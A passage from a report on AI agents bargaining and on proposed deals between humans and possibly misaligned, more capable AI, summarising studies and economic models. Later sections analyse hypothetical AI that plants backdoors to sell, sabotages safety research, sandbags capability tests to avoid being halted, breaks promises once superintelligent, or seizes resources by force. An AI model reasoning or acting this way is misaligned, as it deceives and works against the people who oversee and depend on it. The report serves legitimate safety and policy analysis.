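Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts in which agents promised each other some of the points they would earn for finishing. The game enforced these contracts just as strictly, but the terms were often lopsided. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one agent was due to receive any points from the other. Independent agents that presented an offer as final secured an average of 7.4 points more than they promised in return.

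Enforceability made the agents carry out whatever they had agreed, but it did not make the division fair. The terms depended on what they were bargaining over. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the independent agent struggled to exploit contracts about squares because it had to plan a new route at the same time. If so, an agent that reasons better might be able to exploit these contracts, and the terms would no longer be balanced.

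When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position, the independent one negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they could not. A party that badly needs a deal may therefore protect itself better by hiding its need than by making the contract enforceable.

All the games matched a model with a copy of itself, so one side had a better position but not better reasoning. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that programmed contracts may also do worse outside a small board game, because people cannot foresee every outcome. A program that perfectly enforced the homeowner's solar contract would have no instruction about a new roof if neither side had written one.

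### Helping the client understand the offer

Some clients will want to negotiate for themselves, and software can help them follow the negotiation. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people each play a tenant negotiating with GPT-4 as the landlord. They bargained over one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent would include. Each issue had seven options, and each side saw only its own points for each option.

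The middle option was often a poor compromise. On utilities, it gave the tenant 55 points and the landlord 65. If the rent covered all utilities and cleaning, the tenant would get 100 and the landlord 35. The tenant would gain 45 points and the landlord would lose 30, so both could gain overall if the tenant gave up a little more than 30 points on something else. With seven issues, a person has to track many such exchanges at once.

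Tenants earned a similar share of their maximum points with one issue and with three. Their share fell by roughly one standard deviation from three issues to five, and by about as much again from five to seven. The study did not test four issues, so the most that tenants could handle before their share fell could be three or four. Tenants also became less confident that they had got the best possible outcome as the number of issues grew, which suggests they noticed they were struggling.

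The participants then negotiated again with a visual aid. A grid showed which options the landlord seemed likely to accept, based on its offers so far, and highlighted those that were also good for the tenant. A bar showed how close the two sides were to agreement and which side the likely terms favoured. The aid used only information the tenant already had.

With the aid, tenants no longer did significantly worse as the number of issues rose. The two sides' combined points also increased, so the tenants' gains did not come entirely at the landlord's expense. The aid substantially reduced the value the two sides left unclaimed when they negotiated seven issues, but made almost no difference when they negotiated one. Participants needed fewer turns and found the negotiations less demanding, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the conversations became longer or shorter.

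Everyone negotiated first without the aid and then with it, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people could not forget what the aid had taught them. A separate group that negotiated twice without the aid would have shown how much practice helps. The task was also simpler than many real contracts, since every issue had the same weight and the points for one did not depend on the others. The thirty conditions in the homeowner's contract interact, so she might reach her limit sooner.

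A cleverer landlord could exploit the aid. The aid uses the landlord's offers to estimate what the landlord will accept, and becomes more confident when those offers stay within a narrow range. A landlord willing to include all utilities could repeatedly offer only internet and water. The aid would then steer the tenant away from options the landlord would have accepted.

### Giving both sides comparable agents

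A different approach is to reduce the gap between the agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. The paper discusses "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be useful. The idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society must fairly distribute the things people need whatever their goals. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones.

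A public agent would give people a minimum but would not make them equal, since others could still use better agents or more of them. If everyone had the same public agent, a contractor could practise on a copy until he found a bad contract that it accepted, then offer that contract to all his customers.

Sharp and colleagues raise the objection that a single government supplier could lock people in and weaken competition. They add that limiting agents' power could hold back innovation, and that redistributing computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone. They also ask whether inequality between agents is any less fair than inequality between lawyers, which societies already accept.

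An agent helps only if the other side will deal with it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that online platforms can block or slow customers' agents, often in secret. They argue that anyone allowed to use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms.

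Pattison and colleagues describe another proposal, which is to give agents credentials so that they negotiate only with agents of similar capability. They doubt that inequality between agents will be easy to solve. A single rating may not predict how well an agent bargains, since Qwen3-Max did much better as a buyer than as a seller in Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiments. A firm could also have its best model write the contract and send a weaker, properly matched agent to present it.

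Neither paper reports testing a baseline agent or matching by capability. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that gave both sides the same model, the closest possible match. In the board game, identical agents still agreed to lopsided points contracts when one needed the deal more. In Liang and Xu's experiments, Qwen buyers also took most of the surplus from sellers running the same model. Matching can remove one side's advantage in reasoning, but the client may still have a worse alternative to the deal or be in the role that the model plays badly.

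Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on standard tasks and in controlled negotiations. Researchers could use such tests to estimate how much a person with a free baseline agent loses to someone with the best agent, and how good the baseline agent would have to be to make that loss small.

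## Proposed deals between humans and more capable AI

Nobody has made a deal with an AI far more capable than people, so the evidence consists of models and arguments. Most of it concerns misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, since an AI that fully shared human goals would have no reason to bargain hard.

### What humans can get through exchange alone

Mohseni models humans and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. The result depends mainly on four things:

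- independence, the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure
- the costs each side would suffer if bargaining failed
- bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed
- alignment, the weight the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal

If the AI gives human welfare no weight and humans cannot harm it, it will give up resources only to keep people contributing. If it could produce half of its full output without them, it would lose by giving them more than half of the resources. Humans need enough to be as well off as they were before AI. In one of Mohseni's cases, AI makes resources three times as productive for humans, so a third of the total is enough. In that case, a division can leave both sides better off than no interaction only if the AI could produce less than two thirds of its full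 output alone.

At 50 per cent independence, any human share between a third and a half would work. At 80 per cent, the AI would give humans at most a fifth, which would leave their modelled welfare 29 per cent below the baseline. Making the AI a thousand times more productive changes neither result, because what it could earn alone and what it could earn with human help grow by the same factor.

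Even at 50 per cent independence, humans may not get a good deal. Suppose a breakdown in talks would leave them with half the welfare they had before AI. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, humans get about 29 per cent of the resources under Nash's rule, and their welfare falls 8 per cent below its earlier level. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, they get about 13 per cent of the resources and only half of their earlier welfare. They could measure that share exactly, confirm every year that the AI had delivered it, and correctly conclude that refusing would gain them nothing. They would still be much worse off than if the AI had never existed, because their bargaining power is weak, and better checking would not change that.

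Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A division that would benefit both sides without any alignment existed in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced such a division in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges of values tested, so they are not probabilities.

Humans can demand more if they can hurt the AI. At 80 per cent independence, they would need to be able to impose a loss of more than about 13 per cent of its full output to make the baseline attainable. This leverage shrinks as the AI's output grows. A shutdown that destroys 20 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100 units, but one that produces 1,000 would lose only 2 per cent.

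In this model, once the AI needs nothing from humans and they cannot threaten it, only alignment can keep them above the baseline. The alignment required approaches perfection as the AI becomes more capable, but only if it also keeps wanting more resources. An AI whose goals can be fully satisfied needs less alignment. Mohseni also accepts that an AI that can get everything it wants without taking what humans have could leave them alone, in which case they would keep their baseline without a deal.

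### Why a self-interested AI might limit what it takes

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that even an AI with no concern for people may have reason not to take everything. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will trade. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less. If it has no rivals, it stands to gain over the long term from what people produce.

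Suppose seizing everything would bring the AI 100 units this year but only 20 a year afterwards, because people would have little reason to work. A tax would bring it 60 every year. The tax is better for the AI if it values a unit next year more than half as much as a unit today. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, since a digital system can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

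In the worst case, the AI has only one chance to take what humans have. Humans can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the goods are worth 30 units to the AI, and it could gain 20 by doing something that doesn't involve humans. It will pay in advance unless waiting for delivery reduces the value of the goods by more than a third.

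These arguments give reasons to doubt that a powerful AI would take everything, but they do not show that humans would get a fair share. Thompson acknowledges that the same incentives would apply to a slave-owner who keeps slaves healthy enough to work. Patience restrains the AI in Thompson's model, but in Mohseni's it is one of the advantages that let the AI demand more.

The arguments about rivals, taxes and credit also assume that humans produce something the AI wants. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that an AI that is better than people at everything may still leave mining to them, so that it can spend its computing power on harder problems. Mohseni replies that this works only if the miners' work is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. If a miner produces zinc worth 10 units to the AI but uses land and energy worth 12, the AI gains by doing without the miner.

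### Paying an AI that may be misaligned

Some AI safety researchers propose making deals earlier, with AI that may be misaligned but is not yet strong enough to take over. Such an AI might expect its developer to replace it soon with a successor that has different goals. It could therefore gain by helping humans stay in control in return for payment. In one version, the developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and the AI can direct how the money is spent as long as the spending does no harm.

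Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of seizing all future resources. If humans promise it 2 per cent of those resources, the deal is worth accepting if the AI thinks they are at least 50 per cent likely to keep their promise. If it thinks they are only 20 per cent likely to keep it, they would have to promise 5 per cent. But a larger promise is more tempting to break, so raising the offer may make the AI trust it less. An AI that could achieve most of its goals with few resources would accept much less.

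The first of three kinds of barrier that can prevent these deals is that the gains from trade may be small. An AI company has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future, and the AI may not want what the company can offer, such as money or computing time. If capabilities improve quickly, the period when the company needs a deal and can still offer enough to get one may also be short.

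Another barrier is that humans may be unable to make a credible promise. An AI cannot own property or sue, so a company could put money in an account for it and take the money back later. New managers or a government could also cancel the arrangement.

Humans face the reverse problem when they cannot soon verify what the AI promises. A deal made with one copy of the AI may not bind other copies, and later training may change the AI's goals.

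A generous offer can make up for some doubt about whether either side will deliver. But if either side has almost nothing to gain or almost no trust in the other, the deal isn't worth making.

### Buying what humans can check on delivery

One suggestion is to buy things that humans can verify as soon as they receive them. Suppose an AI says it has hidden several backdoors (secret ways in) in its developer's software and offers to reveal them for $100,000 each. Engineers can test whether each one gives them access, and the developer pays only for those that do. The developer doesn't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the hiding places.

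Testing three disclosed backdoors can confirm that they work, but it can't rule out a fourth. An AI that expects the offer could also plant backdoors to sell them. The company could reduce that risk by paying only for backdoors that were in its records before anyone mentioned a reward.

Now suppose the company wants to buy a year of honest research on making later AI systems safe. The AI delivers a plausible report. Reviewers can check its calculations, but they cannot tell whether the AI left out its best idea. If the company pays on delivery, it rewards a report that looks good to people who understand the subject less well than the AI does.

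The company could delay payment until investigators have better tools to look for sabotage. Suppose sabotage is worth $3 million to the AI and investigators would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. A delayed payment of more than $10 million would make honesty the better choice if the AI were certain that the company would pay. If the AI thought the company was only 50 per cent likely to pay, the payment would have to exceed $20 million. Delay makes the AI's work easier to check, but it also makes the deal depend more on the company's promise to pay.

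A promise never to seize power is even harder to verify, because an AI that behaves well today may only have lacked an opportunity. The company could instead ask the AI to give up a particular means of seizing power, such as a stolen password. This would give less protection, but the company could test it by confirming that the password no longer works.

### Whether an AI can trust a human offer

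Humans control most of what an AI sees, so it may be unable to tell an honest offer from a trick. Suppose a company considers paying an AI $10 million for a year of honest work. It could save the money by forging the contract and training the AI on invented reports of past payments. If the AI cannot tell the difference, it will behave the same way in both cases, so a company that cares only about cost will choose the forgery. An AI that can follow this reasoning will ignore every such offer, so lying gains the company nothing, and even a company that intends to pay cannot make a deal.

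The argument makes two questionable assumptions, that a convincing forgery is possible and that it costs less than keeping the promise. A false story has to fit everything else the AI knows, and small inconsistencies can expose it. The AI could also ask to deal through an outsider whose writing style it knows well. And if later AI systems learn of the deception, they may refuse offers worth far more than $10 million to the company.

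An AI that does advanced AI research might be especially hard to fool, because it needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful, including how well developers can implant false beliefs. It could use that knowledge to judge which evidence would take too much effort to fake. It might also reason that if humans have deceived it about everything, nothing it does will help, so it should act as if the world is roughly as it seems.

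These replies don't fully answer the argument. Developers can already give models plausible false beliefs by training them on large numbers of invented documents, and they have safety reasons to improve such methods. A test of how an AI behaves when it thinks nobody is watching works only if the AI believes the scenario. As a company gets better at running these tests, an AI has less reason to believe the company's offers. A public policy of never lying about deals would help only if the company kept to it and the AI could tell that the policy was real.

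Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because the company could retrain it if it admits that it is misaligned. One suggestion is to tell every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned. The company would then learn nothing from the conversation unless the AI accepted the deal.

### Contract and property rights for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The proposal concerns AI of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. The paper starts from a game in which humans and AI can attack or ignore each other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would get more if neither did.

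A contract not to attack would not solve this, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce the contract and nobody to sue. Ordinary contracts are easier to enforce. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing time, a court could make either side pay for breaking the agreement. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are together worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack.

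The result depends heavily on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking is still better. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome even when trade is valuable, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that legal rights would give each side a reason to expect peace.

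The terms of a peace between humans and AI depend on what each side could expect to win by fighting. In one example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, the AI could expect about 93 per cent from fighting and would reject any division that left humans more than about 7 per cent.

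An AI could gradually acquire enough computing power to win a conflict through a long series of fair trades, even if each buyer of a vaccine, for example, can test it and find that it was worth the price. Salib and Goldstein would let the law stop recognising an AI's property and contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. Somebody would have to notice this in time, and no single buyer could. Salib and Goldstein also accept that cooperation fails at the limit of AI power.

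### Promises that a much stronger AI could break

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an If Anyone Builds It essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a young AI that offers humans a share of the future if they let it become superintelligent. The researchers expect it to break the promise, because they doubt that training would give it anything like a human sense of honour, and because humans could not punish it once it was superintelligent.

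A more capable AI might keep its promises only to parties that could have predicted a betrayal. It would then be like a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics, because they would catch him lying, but sells broken cars to everyone else.

Some computer programs can predict each other in this way. The institute's researchers designed a program called FairBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. Two FairBots cooperate even if they were written in different programming languages. Humans cannot read an AI in this way, let alone predict what it will do once it is far more capable. The AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would then have to check the tools.

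An interactive proof would hold up even against a much cleverer prover, so *If Anyone Builds It* goes too far in suggesting that an AI able to design robust safeguards could always make them easy to bypass. But an interactive proof needs a precise question, and nobody knows how to put "this AI will keep its promise once it is superintelligent" in a form that a proof could settle. Debate before a weaker judge has a similar difficulty, because the judge cannot observe the future conduct being debated.

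The objection applies much less to deals that end before the AI becomes stronger. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AI systems may keep their word. For example, if an AI reveals a backdoor and engineers close it, the AI cannot take back the information by later changing its mind.

### Agreements made before power shifts

Mohseni considers a case where humans can still stop the development of a more capable AI. Suppose the present arrangement gives each side 50. Further development would raise the total to 1,000, but the AI would then be strong enough to leave humans only 20. Humans who foresee this will stop development, and both sides will lose the possible gains. If the AI could bind itself now to leave humans 60, they would let development continue and it would keep 940.

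Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans wastefully stop development in 65 per cent of the situations tested when the AI gives no weight to their welfare, and in 86 per cent when it gives their welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1. The partly aligned AI treats them so well at first that they have more to lose by continuing. The wasteful stops disappear only when the weight is close to 1.

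Uncertainty about who will end up stronger can make an early agreement easier to reach. If two parties each have an even chance of controlling everything later, and each would gain more from its first half of the resources than from its second, both would prefer a guaranteed half to the gamble. Once one of them learns that it will win, it no longer has a reason to sign.

But early agreements also require the parties to divide things they know little about. A treaty that lists land, energy and computer chips would omit a resource that nobody has discovered yet, just as the homeowner's contract omitted the roof. Promising humans a tenth of everything, listed or not, would formally cover such a resource. But humans would still need a way to find out what "everything" included, and a much more capable AI would know that long before they did.

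Humans may also misjudge how much time they have. If they plan to stop development as soon as tests show that an AI is highly capable, the AI has a reason to do badly on the tests. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI and the tests detect 40 per cent of attempts to hide ability. Hiding is then worthwhile if the AI loses less than 60 by doing it. Mohseni points out that an aligned AI may hide its ability for the same reason, so concealment would not prove that its goals were bad.

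Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt development. Mohseni also recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. An early agreement would need an enforcer that the AI could not later outwit. If that enforcer is another AI, humans have to know whether it cares about them.
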